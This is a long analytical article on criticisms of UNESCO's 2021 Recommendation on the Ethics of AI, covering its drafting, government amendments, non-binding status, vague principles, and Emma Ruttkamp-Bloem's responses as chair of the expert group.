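# Criticisms of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem's responses

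## The Recommendation, its drafting and Ruttkamp-Bloem's part in it

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* sets out ethical norms and policy advice on AI, mainly for governments. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021, and UNESCO published it in 2022. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, chaired the group of experts that wrote the first draft. Critics have since raised several objections to the text. Ruttkamp-Bloem seldom answers critics by name, but much of what she has said and written bears on their objections.

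### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, can set international norms in forms including conventions and recommendations. A convention, such as the 1960 Convention against Discrimination in Education, is a treaty. It needs a two-thirds majority to pass and is binding under international law only on states that later ratify or otherwise accept it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and is not ratified. The General Conference uses it to set out principles and norms and to invite member states to apply them through their own laws and institutions. A state that does not apply them breaches no treaty, but it must still report periodically to UNESCO on the steps it has taken.

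Lawyers distinguish between hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of legally binding treaties, statutes and regulations, while soft law consists of agreed international norms that guide conduct but create no legal obligation. The Recommendation is soft law because, under its operative clause, member states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". The same clause mentions "whatever legislative or other measures may be required", since a parliament can make a soft norm binding in its own country.

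### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation has a preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs. The drafters declined to give a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. They covered systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", from initial research to dismantling. Their term "AI actors" includes programmers, companies, universities, public bodies and end-users.

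The core of the document has three layers, each more concrete than the one above it. The values are ideals, the principles explain them in more detail, and the policy areas contain measures for governments to take.

| Layer | Headings |
|---|---|
| Four values | Human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity; environment and ecosystem flourishing; diversity and inclusiveness; living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
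| Ten principles | Proportionality and do no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration |
| Eleven policy areas | Ethical impact assessment; ethical governance and stewardship; data policy; health and social well-being; economy and labour; education and research; culture; communication and information; gender; environment and ecosystems; development and international cooperation |

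The provisions on the environment are a typical example of how the Recommendation's values, principles and policy areas connect. Under the value of environmental flourishing, everyone involved with an AI system should reduce its environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. The principle of sustainability adds continuous assessment of AI's human, social, cultural, economic and environmental effects. Under the policy area on the environment, states should ensure that AI actors favour methods that use data, energy and resources sparingly, and where the damage to the environment is disproportionate, "AI should not be used".

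Some provisions are blunt. Under the principle of proportionality, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Under the policy area on governance, states should not give AI systems legal personality, so that responsibility always falls on a person or an organisation. Under the policy area on health, states should make sure that people can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system imitating one, and can refuse to deal with the AI system. Other provisions are much looser. States "are encouraged" to consider certification schemes, and should encourage organisations to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer. The usual verb is "should", and "must" appears mostly where the drafters were restating existing duties under human rights law.

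The Recommendation also commits UNESCO to developing two procedures for putting it into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology uses a questionnaire to review how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines the likely effects of a particular AI system. UNESCO offers help with both to "interested Member States", a qualifier that governments inserted during the negotiations.

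### The experts' draft

Governments fixed the form of the instrument before the expert group existed. In November 2019 the General Conference instructed UNESCO's Director-General to prepare a standard-setting instrument on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation" and to submit it to the next session, in 2021. That decision followed a preliminary study by COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, an independent body that advises UNESCO. The drafters therefore could not choose to write a treaty, so criticism of the text for not being binding applies more to the states that commissioned it than to the drafters.

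In March 2020 the Director-General appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, 24 independent specialists from all of UNESCO's regions. Engineering News reported in June that Ruttkamp-Bloem had been elected its chair. She told the magazine that there was no global instrument yet because the technology was disruptive, its effects on different parts of society were complex, and countries differed in their readiness for AI. The novelty of the subject, she said, had little to do with it. She wanted an instrument that would keep humans at the centre of their interactions with AI. She saw her most important task as finding ways to reflect every group member's contribution.

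The group worked online because of the pandemic. It wrote a first version in about six weeks, between the end of March and early May 2020, and a public consultation followed from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 responses to an online consultation, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 more in workshops that partner organisations ran. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. The experts then had from August until early September to revise their text, which cannot have left much time for each comment. The result, dated 7 September 2020, is the last version that the experts themselves settled. Its cover page has a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of UNESCO's member states.

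### What governments did with it

From that point, governments and UNESCO's Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, controlled the text. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments, many with proposed wording, and the Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working them in. An intergovernmental meeting chaired by Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait then negotiated the draft in two online sessions, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) puts attendance at around 300 people, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, one of them the United States.

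Delegates covered only a very small part of the draft at the April session. They therefore held informal consultations on 12 days over three weeks, for more than 40 hours in all, and discussed over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They had no power to make decisions in these consultations. At the June session, delegates approved the paragraphs one by one, and some states reopened arguments they had already lost.

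The insertion most relevant to criticisms of the text came from Russia, which proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the operative clause. The experts' draft of that clause had recommended that member states "apply the provisions of this Recommendation". Several delegations thought the point was already understood, but they accepted the words.

Other changes between the September 2020 draft and the adopted text went in the same direction. The experts had written that ethical values and principles can "powerfully shape" rights-based policies and legal norms; in the adopted preamble, they "can help develop and implement" them. The experts expected global ethical standards to play a part in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms". Some delegates objected that nobody had a mandate to harmonise such norms, and the final phrase is "developing AI-related norms". The experts had also wanted global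 cooperation to ensure that AI strategies were not guided only by "national and commercial interests and economic competition". The adopted preamble replaces this with a milder hope that ethical principles will guide national strategies. The opening list of ethical issues now has "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military applications) where the draft had "weaponization". Ruttkamp-Bloem had named lethal autonomous weapons among the threats from AI in her June 2020 interview. Some of these edits may come from the Secretariat's revision and not from the meetings, but all of them came after the experts had handed over their draft.

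Delegates also resisted many attempts to weaken the text. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation and wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but failed on both. Japan argued against closing off discussion of legal personality for AI, but the provision stayed. The British delegation asked for the source of a paragraph on human interconnectedness, which was Ubuntu, the African philosophy that people are human through other people. The paragraph stayed, although the value it belongs to no longer has the experts' heading about living in harmony.

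When Russia and Iran asked for the reference to domestic legislation, a large majority of delegates answered that the instrument was non-binding and that each country's laws were safe anyway. In the last debate, on the role of business, delegates agreed not to weaken the language too much, partly because the preceding paragraph by then included the phrase "voluntary basis". By the rapporteur's account, the text's voluntary status therefore helped protect some of its stronger wording. The benefit of this depends on how much strong wording matters in a text that states may decline to apply.

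UNESCO's record of these talks mentions Ruttkamp-Bloem once, not by name but as chair of the Bureau, the expert group's steering committee. The University of Pretoria (2021) confirms that she held this post. Some governments feared that readers would take the preamble's passage on law and ethics to mean that human rights law was unfit for purpose and that ethics would replace it. She assured them that the drafters did not intend to replace law in any way, and that ethical reflection can help people understand the issues. Her reply only partly satisfied them. Delegates insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law at the top and ethical principles as guidance while technology moves quickly.

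The General Conference adopted the text that November. The framework of four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas was in place before the delegates first met, and the experts can fairly take credit or blame for much of what is in it. But the voluntary clause and the more cautious preamble date from after the experts handed over their draft, so when Ruttkamp-Bloem answers for the adopted text, she answers partly for wording that her group did not write.

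### Ruttkamp-Bloem's work and present posts

Ruttkamp-Bloem came to the job as a philosopher of science who had moved into the ethics of AI. The University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020) lists research interests including fairness and transparency in data ethics, artificial morality in machines, the effects of social robots on human contact, and AI and sustainability in Africa. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, adds the ethics of autonomous weapons. The university's announcement marked her appointment to COMEST, where she was the only South African among the then 18 experts. She said at the time that her focus was always to ensure "that a voice from Africa is heard" in discussions of the values guiding science and technology.

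By the World Science Forum in 2022, Ruttkamp-Bloem was COMEST's rapporteur and belonged to the expert group working on how to implement the Recommendation. She later became COMEST's chair. A World Economic Forum profile online in July 2026 lists her as the current chair, head of Pretoria's philosophy department, and leader of the AI ethics group at the Centre for AI Research, a South African network. UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) lists her membership as running until 2027.

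Ruttkamp-Bloem is a former member of the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, although a biography from the Dutch think tank HCSS still lists her as a current member. António Guterres launched it in 2023 to develop recommendations for the safe governance of AI. It proposed an international scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

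Ruttkamp-Bloem led the group that drafted the Recommendation and contributed to the instruments for implementing it. According to her World Economic Forum profile, she still works with UNESCO through two of its AI ethics initiatives, AI Ethics without Borders and Women4EthicalAI. She knows first-hand how the wording came about and has an obvious interest in the text's success, and both affect how much weight her answers deserve.

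Critics object that the Recommendation is not binding, so governments and companies can ignore it without legal consequence. They also object that its principles are too vague for people who build, buy or regulate AI systems to apply, and that the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was outside UNESCO when the member states adopted it.

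## The objection that the Recommendation is not legally binding

IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a news agency report published three days after the adoption, already contained the core of this objection. According to the report, states could apply the text on a "voluntary" basis, and UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for the mass surveillance that the text rules out. Such a government can join in adopting the Recommendation and continue its surveillance, because no court can make it comply.

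The Recommendation gives people harmed by AI systems no way to bring a complaint, and it gives no one the power to inspect or fine. Each state monitors its own policies, and UNESCO "can contribute" methods and collect examples of good practice. States "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an AI observatory. According to UNESCO's record of the 2021 negotiations, the Russian delegation objected even to these provisions, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that such a long section on it was premature. Many delegations disagreed, and the section stayed.

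Companies have even fewer obligations under the Recommendation than states do. The drafters addressed it to governments and offered everyone else "ethical guidance". A few provisions do apply to companies. All stakeholders "should respect, promote and protect" the values, and developers from countries with ethical standards on AI should follow those standards when exporting to countries without them. But a company that ignores these provisions is not accountable to anyone for doing so. Delegates also removed the word "rights" from passages on access to information and on being told about algorithmic processing, though they kept it for privacy. So if a company never tells someone that an algorithm decided their case, that person cannot even cite the Recommendation as declaring a right to know.

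Global Partners Digital (GPD), a British organisation that works on human rights online, followed the negotiations closely. In *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), it reported that many states had made clear that the instrument was "entirely voluntary". GPD still expected it to have "significant normative value" as the first AI-specific instrument that governments had negotiated at the global level, and thought it might inform the laws then under discussion in the European Union and the Council of Europe. GPD's complaints were about content. It wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights, while the final text says only that life and death decisions should not, "as a rule", be left to AI.

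In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, a guest post for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, the lawyer Marco Pasqua is also sympathetic to soft law but calls enforcement its main limitation. Compliance depends on reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal rules, which states or firms may ignore when commercial or political pressure is strong. He thinks that only hard law can prohibit abusive uses of AI and give victims a remedy, and that an ethical charter cannot settle who is criminally liable when an AI system is involved in a crime. He also sees limits in binding law. The International Labour Organization's convention on workplace safety dates from 1981, but many states ratified it only in recent years, and it is unclear whether its general duties can be applied effectively to workplaces that AI helps to run.

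### What a state must still do

States still have two legally binding duties under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a treaty that every member has accepted. Within a year of the end of the session that adopted a recommendation, each state must submit it to its "competent authorities", meaning the bodies with power to act on it, such as a parliament or ministry. It must also report to UNESCO on the action it has taken. The General Conference decides when and how states report, and usually requires reports on recommendations every four years. Pasqua attributes the reporting duty to the Recommendation itself, but it comes from the Constitution, so a state that never reports is in breach of a treaty. A state can meet this duty by truthfully reporting that it has done nothing.

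Member states face little penalty for failing to report. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a member that falls far enough behind with its contributions loses its vote in the General Conference, but a missing report carries no such penalty. The Constitution also prohibits UNESCO from intervening in matters "essentially within [members'] domestic jurisdiction", which would cover much of what a government does with AI at home. Disputes over the meaning of the Constitution can go to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal. These could in principle include a dispute over the duty to report, but not one over whether a state's use of facial recognition is ethical.

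The system therefore relies on indirect pressure. Other governments, journalists and campaigners can compare a state's reports with its conduct, which gives a government that cares about its reputation a reason to improve. Some states then copy the Recommendation's provisions into national law, where courts can enforce them. Pasqua describes soft law as a "living laboratory" in which governments try out ideas such as risk assessments before making them compulsory.

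Pasqua's best examples of non-binding texts shaping binding law come from outside UNESCO. He traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, and the Council of Europe's AI convention to preparatory work by one of the Council's committees. In both cases, the body that issued the non-binding text was part of an organisation already considering binding rules, whereas UNESCO's General Conference had asked only for a recommendation. Pasqua also lists the Recommendation among several international frameworks that national laws "draw on and reflect", but he doesn't trace any particular provision to it.

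K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development, argues that agreements without penalties for non-compliance attract more participants and are easier to adapt as technology changes. It describes UNESCO as the most influential of the international organisations in the field, largely because so many states adopted its text. The lack of penalties plausibly explains why governments that agree on little else could accept the Recommendation. But the number of states that accept a norm is weak evidence of its effect when they face no penalty for breaking it, and K4DD itself calls the Recommendation only "theoretically effective".

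### Comparison with two binding instruments

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence are the obvious comparisons to the Recommendation. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and states outside Europe can join its convention.

| | UNESCO Recommendation | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
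| Who has legal duties | Nobody, apart from states' duties to submit and report | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, including many based elsewhere | States that ratify it |
| Consequence of a breach | Criticism | Fines and other orders from regulators | Scrutiny by other parties, and whatever remedies national law provides |
| Status | Adopted in November 2021 | In force since August 2024, with the duties for high-risk systems postponed | Open for signature since September 2024; no ratifications as of March 2026 |

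Social scoring is a useful test case because the Recommendation and the AI Act both reject it. It means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse as a result. Under the Recommendation, a city government that buys a social scoring system from a company should not use it. A resident can quote the relevant paragraph, and the state, which writes its own reports to UNESCO, might mention the matter in the next one.

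If the city is in the EU, both the company and the city are breaking the law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) analyses 13 documents on AI governance from international bodies and explains why the EU AI Act differs from the rest. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies without further national legislation. It binds private companies as well as governments, and people can rely on it in ordinary national courts. It also covers providers outside the EU if the results of their systems affect people inside it. Under Article 99, the fine for a prohibited practice can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

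The convention falls between the two. A state that ratifies it takes on duties under international law, including a duty to provide remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. But each party can choose whether to apply these duties directly to private companies or to deal with the companies through other measures. The convention has no court of its own, and parties report to a conference of the parties, a procedure similar to UNESCO's. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Golpayegani and colleagues counted the EU and 18 countries as signatories in March 2026, but none had ratified it, so at that point the resident could not have relied on it anywhere.

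Binding law can also take years to apply. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties make up a large part of the Act and cover systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. UNESCO took two years to go from a mandate to an adopted text, while the EU will have taken about seven to go from a proposal to the full set of duties. The objection still stands, because European regulators can already fine companies for breaking the Act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025, and UNESCO has no such power. But a government that waits for binding rules may go without any for years.

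### Ruttkamp-Bloem's position

Ruttkamp-Bloem accepts the premise of the objection. In *Reflections on AI*, a 2024 interview with the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute (TUM IEAI), she named the relationship between AI ethics and human rights law as the most important issue in AI ethics. She said that ethics, which she called "soft law", cannot in some cases do what human rights law does for governance. She added that the UN advisory body on AI, of which she was then a member, had made international law the bottom line for any AI governance.

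Ruttkamp-Bloem rejects the idea that ethics therefore has no role. She said there was no need for principles that "hang somehow in the air" while nobody acts on them or explains them. In her view, AI ethics makes responsible AI possible and is "the first kind of flag" for human rights breaches. She was stating a general position and did not mention any critic of the Recommendation's legal status.

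Ruttkamp-Bloem had explained the link between ethics and law more fully before the Recommendation was adopted, in the interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*. It was published by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute that was an official observer of the drafting. The interviewer welcomed the text's reliance on values rather than legal norms. Ruttkamp-Bloem replied that values are not legal norms but are "supposed to guide the shaping of legal norms", and that ethics is much more dynamic than international law. She said that legislation should still comply with human rights and international law.

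Her argument runs roughly as follows. A new technology starts to affect people before any legislature has considered it. Ethical reflection identifies what is at stake, such as privacy or dignity, and shows where existing law does not protect it. This gives lawmakers a reason to act and some idea of what the law should achieve. UNESCO similarly claims in a flyer that the Recommendation "anticipates moral obligations yet to be codified".

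The point about speed is plausible for ethical reflection, which can begin as soon as someone notices a problem. It is a weaker defence of the Recommendation, because 193 governments fixed its wording in 2021. Those governments were also wary of giving ethics the leading role. The experts' draft based the framework for AI on ethics as well as human rights, but the adopted preamble lists international and national law first, then human rights, then ethics.

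Her other argument is against the alternative, letting the industry regulate itself. In her March 2023 lecture slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2023) listed the downsides of self-regulation, including human rights violations, bias, problems over privacy and data ownership, and "ethics blue-washing", in which companies make themselves look more ethical than they are. She wrote that global regulation "remains necessary" because the risks cross borders and affect future generations. She also mentioned "ethics dumping", moving work to countries where the rules are weak.

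This is a good argument for public rules, but it does not show that voluntary public rules are enough. A company is as free to disregard UNESCO's principles as it is to disregard its own. However, it cannot rewrite the Recommendation when it becomes inconvenient, as it could its own code, so critics have a fixed standard to quote. A fixed standard is useful, but much weaker than the word "regulation" suggests. Ruttkamp-Bloem uses the word broadly, in phrases such as "global AI ethics regulation", and her slides do not distinguish binding rules from voluntary ones.

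In the Munich interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that people have "ethical entitlements" that place positive duties on governments and on everyone else who develops or uses AI, which would include companies. They must make sure that AI does not threaten anyone's ability to attain a life of well-being. A critic could accept this and still ask what happens to a company that fails in its duty.

### The Johannesburg cameras

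In the Rathenau interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem gave her most concrete account of where the pressure would come from. Asked how to build people's understanding of AI in rural Africa, she said that an international recommendation has to be abstract to win global approval, but that ordinary people need examples. She gave the example of Johannesburg, which "is now full of surveillance cameras". She hoped the Recommendation would help more and more people to say that they want to know what happens to the information collected, and that privacy is their basic right. She said that if people ask such questions, insist on answers and receive guidance on their rights to a response, the result will be "a truly ethical and global AI community".

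In the example, residents have to do the enforcing. They first have to know that the cameras collect information about them and that someone may analyse it. The Recommendation can help with this, since awareness and literacy is one of its ten principles. Residents then question whoever runs the cameras, and they can cite an international text that rejects mass surveillance. If the answers are poor, they keep pressing until the operator changes its practice or the government changes the rules. Ruttkamp-Bloem still held this view two years later, when she wrote in her slides that civil society is "the most powerful weapon" against potentially harmful AI systems.

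Public pressure of this kind can work, and citizens can apply it without permission from UNESCO or anyone else. But her own description includes guidance on people's rights to a response, and in Johannesburg those rights come from hard law. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act lets people ask an organisation what information it holds about them and complain to a regulator if it refuses, with exceptions for some police and security work. Ruttkamp-Bloem does not mention the Act in the interview, but without a law of this kind the operator could decline to answer. The case therefore shows how informed citizens can make existing law effective, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do without law.

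She also told the Rathenau Instituut that public awareness programmes in Africa reach only people in cities, and even there miss the poorest. Some rural communities have no electricity, and people with more urgent needs often do not care about AI. She proposes sending trained "digital ambassadors" to talk with communities in person, as Rwanda has done. This depends on a government that wants its citizens to ask questions. The governments in the IPS report, which already use AI to watch their populations, have little reason to pay for it.

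### Where no law follows

Ruttkamp-Bloem's account of soft law as a warning works well when a legislature is willing to act, because national law will then supply the penalties that the Recommendation lacks. (How often this has happened since 2021 is covered in the discussion of the Recommendation's influence.) If the legislature is unwilling, the warning changes nothing for the person harmed. Her reply identifies a use for soft law, but the critics' objection was that the Recommendation cannot be enforced, and she largely agrees with them on that.

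During the negotiations, delegates kept a reference to protecting whistle-blowers because some countries might treat them as a threat. Russia and Iran then asked UNESCO to record that their legislation made no such distinction and that the provision would therefore be meaningless in their national context. An employee who exposed an abusive AI system in either country would be relying on a provision that the government had already called meaningless there.

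Pasqua expects compliance to lag where states have only soft law, and sees significant risks in high-stakes uses. He gives India and Australia as examples of countries without a general AI statute. His expectation is reasonable, but he does not measure compliance in such countries or in those with binding rules.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's remarks suggest that she sees the danger. She told the Munich institute that a single place without protection is a problem for everyone, and that some people will have only international regulation to rely on. Those people have no national law for ethics to guide, and a voluntary text is poor protection against their own government. She also told the Rathenau Instituut that she would love to see a concerted effort to show that AI's impact on humanity is regulated wherever it occurs. Both remarks fit better with the Recommendation as a step towards binding rules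 than as a substitute for them, though she does not call for a treaty in either.

The next global step so far has been another document that, like the Recommendation, is not legally binding. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. It calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules and to address the harm that AI systems do. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany notes that the resolution's preamble refers to UNESCO's work among the sources that help develop human rights standards for AI. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

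## The objection that its principles are too vague

Critics say that the Recommendation's wording often makes it hard to work out what it requires, even for governments that want to follow it. They complain that it leaves important terms undefined, has no rule for settling conflicts between its principles, and gives little instruction to the people who build AI systems. Ruttkamp-Bloem has made a similar criticism of AI ethics guidelines in general.

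### Undefined terms

Angshuman Kaushik reviewed the Recommendation for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, in a report by Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2022). Kaushik picked out a clause under which states and companies should take "appropriate measures" to monitor every phase of an AI system's life cycle. The Recommendation does not define the phrase, and Kaushik called guidance on its meaning "imperative". Without a definition, a company that checks its system every hour and one that checks it once a year could both claim to comply.

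Kaushik also questioned a clause on AI systems that governments acquire for sensitive uses, including in the courts. Under this clause, oversight bodies such as data protection authorities should monitor the systems' social and economic effects. Kaushik asked whether such an authority can oversee an independent judiciary, and how its role would fit with that of the higher courts. EU data protection law deals with much the same problem in one sentence, which bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. UNESCO could have added a similar sentence, and governments would probably not have objected.

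GPD, commenting on the final wording, was more worried about broad terms such as "ethical values", "quality of life" and "just" societies, which it said were undefined. The Recommendation lets people define quality of life for themselves, as long as the result does not violate human rights or dignity. GPD noted that other undefined terms have no such limit, so governments might interpret them in ways that conflict with human rights law. For example, a government could decide that a just society is an orderly one and use that definition to defend software for tracking protesters. The provision against mass surveillance would count against this reading, but the Recommendation does not define mass surveillance either.

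### Conflicts between principles

The Montreal report also summarises a 2019 survey in which Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics. No principle appeared in all of them. Even where the documents agreed on a principle, they differed over what it meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to apply it. They also left unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

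The Recommendation came later and handles conflicts somewhat better. UNESCO (2021) acknowledges that values and principles may conflict and asks that each case be assessed in context. Any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate. Decision-makers should also consult those with a stake in the decision.

Suppose a hospital wants to explain an AI system's diagnosis by showing the patient similar past cases. This would serve transparency but could expose other patients' records. Under the Recommendation, the hospital should ask whether it can give a useful explanation with less personal data, and consult patients. This advice is sensible and rules out careless answers, but it does not specify how much explanation the hospital should give up for a given gain in privacy.

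A fixed ranking of principles would probably be worse than none, since privacy should only sometimes outweigh transparency. Constitutions also contain vague and competing rights, but court rulings gradually make them more precise. UNESCO has no body that rules on individual cases, so each hospital or ministry has to interpret the principles with almost no precedent.

### Instructions for people who build systems

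Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, argued that ethics guides remained too abstract for the people who design AI systems. They surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six more people. In the survey, 91% thought designing AI products ethically was very important. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. Interviewees complained that there were too many frameworks and that their principles were unclear.

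About 41% of the study's respondents said that their companies claimed to follow principles of privacy and security, but only 7% mentioned solidarity, which is central to the Recommendation's value of living in interconnected societies. This suggests that ideas like solidarity would need the most explanation. Engineers already have methods for encrypting data or restricting access to it, but no comparable methods for building solidarity into software. The study did not cover the Recommendation, however, and its sample is too small for precise estimates.

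The Recommendation lacks technical instructions partly because it was written mainly for governments, but programmers and companies still need a way to turn its principles into design decisions.

### Ruttkamp-Bloem's own criticism

In December 2020, three months after her group finished its draft, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2020) wrote in *The quest for actionable AI ethics* that AI ethics guidelines "seem to have no significant impact on AI practices" and warned that trustworthy AI could become "nothing more than a nice ideal". She held that guidance should be "actionable", meaning that people can and do act on it. She was writing about guidelines in general, but it is fair to apply this standard to the Recommendation too.

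Part of her remedy is for people from different disciplines to work together. A philosopher may have a careful account of fairness but not know how engineers train a model, and the engineers may lack such an account. She later told TUM IEAI that it was unfair and irresponsible to expect technologists to answer questions about structural bias or the geopolitics of the AI business, and that people in the humanities had to learn how the technology works.

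The other part is virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from good character and habits instead of rules. An engineer who habitually asks whom a system might harm can notice a problem that no guideline lists. Ruttkamp-Bloem wants everyone involved with AI to take responsibility for their own actions and hold others accountable for theirs. She wants this to build what she calls "AI ethics capital", meaning individuals' knowledge, skills and competence, which shape their habits and inform their country's guidelines. A country with more of it should write better guidelines and have more people able to apply them.

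Ruttkamp-Bloem combines these ideas in what she calls dynamic AI ethics, which is ongoing reflection that adapts to new technology. She told the Munich institute that the Recommendation itself defines AI ethics as a dynamic system. She calls it "almost a meta ethics", in which people also ask where their norms and values come from. This is a reason not to define every term permanently. For example, monitoring that suits photo-sorting software will not suit an AI agent that can send emails and spend money.

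Her approach could make vague guidance more useful, because a trained and conscientious person needs fewer instructions. But it helps little if employers don't let that person act, or if whoever decides to launch the product has other priorities. Morley and colleagues raise this problem with virtue ethics. Nearly a quarter of their respondents thought everyone working on an AI system should be responsible for its ethics, but the interviewees warned that engineers who feel responsible risk retaliation and burnout without support from management. Only 13% of respondents thought a company's executives should hold a degree of responsibility.

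Ruttkamp-Bloem later extended her criticism to the vocabulary of AI ethics. *Re-imagining Current AI Ethics Policy Debates* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2022) starts from complaints that existing AI ethics regulations were ineffective. She argued that policy debates were still "deeply Cartesian", roughly meaning that they treat human minds as separate from the technology people use. She drew on the philosopher Andy Clark's idea that tools can extend the mind, and on work about how technology shapes people's values. Her alternative uses the notions of "extended moral agency" and "moral affordance". This may be a better theory of how people and machines affect each other, but an engineer who finds "solidarity" unhelpful will not find "moral affordance" much more useful.

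### Her case for general wording

The record of the negotiations supports Ruttkamp-Bloem's point that only an abstract text could win global approval, since delegates argued at length even over fairly general provisions. She also argues, on philosophical grounds, that cultures can share a value and express it differently.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's usual example is privacy. She wrote in her 2023 slides that privacy is a core right in all cultures, but that a collectivist culture built around duties may express it differently from an individualist culture built around rights. For example, on an individualist view, a company that wants to record speakers of a small language to train a voice assistant needs each speaker's consent. On a more collectivist view, it may also need the community's agreement, because the recordings reveal something about everyone who shares the language. A definition of privacy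 that considered only the individual would leave out this second requirement.

In her slides, Ruttkamp-Bloem made epistemic justice a condition of global regulation and asked people to recognise "each other's interpretations of the world". Epistemic justice means that people should have fair standing as sources and interpreters of knowledge. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguished two kinds of epistemic injustice. Testimonial injustice means giving someone's word less credit because of who they are. Hermeneutical injustice means that a group lacks the means to make sense of its experience or explain it to others. Ruttkamp-Bloem sees both in Africa's exclusion from global debates on AI.

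Ruttkamp-Bloem acknowledges a drawback of her position, which is that abstract values alienate technologists when they come without any interpretation. But she has also written that expressing values in the terms of one dominant culture alienates whole countries and continents. She proposes that the people affected interpret the values together, within the limits of international law. Those limits partly address GPD's fear that governments will invent their own meanings, though she was not replying to GPD. Her proposal leaves open who decides when an interpretation exceeds them.

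The argument from culture also explains some kinds of vagueness much better than others. Communities may well disagree about what privacy protects, but cultural differences are less likely to have prevented UNESCO from listing a few things that "appropriate measures" for monitoring should include, such as keeping records of errors and naming someone to review them.

In her slides, Ruttkamp-Bloem gives a test for whether a text is actionable. The text should be "concrete enough to make an impact", firm and open enough that people adhere to it, and supple enough to remain valid in the future. The provision against social scoring is quite concrete and firm. The "appropriate measures" clause is supple enough that it will probably remain valid, but it is not concrete. She links the test to the Recommendation's policy actions and to countries' readiness, so she does not expect the principles to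 pass it alone.

### How "Living in harmony" changed

The experts tried to write one of the values in terms from outside the West. Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that they first called it "living in harmony". They drew on Ubuntu for the idea that if I deny another person's dignity, I deny my own, and on Latin American and Asian traditions for the idea of harmony between people and nature. She thought Europeans took such things for granted and so felt no need to write them down.

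In the September 2020 draft (UNESCO, 2020), the heading was "Living in harmony and peace". The experts wrote that each human belongs to a greater whole, that harm to others diminishes this whole, and that people should seek consensus with each other and harmony with nature. After the negotiations, the heading became "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The greater whole now "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive", and the call for consensus and harmony became a call for care. The new wording loses much of the idea that harming someone else also damages oneself.

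Ruttkamp-Bloem has since called the result a solid compromise and regretted that so much of the cultural content was lost. She has objected to the assumption that a value not expressed in Western terms must breach international law or lack force.

There was a reasonable case for dropping "harmony", whatever the governments' motives. China's leaders made a "harmonious society" official policy in the 2000s, and Chinese internet users soon adopted "harmonised" as slang for censored. But the replacement heading contains "just", one of the words GPD listed as undefined, so the governments replaced one vague term with another.

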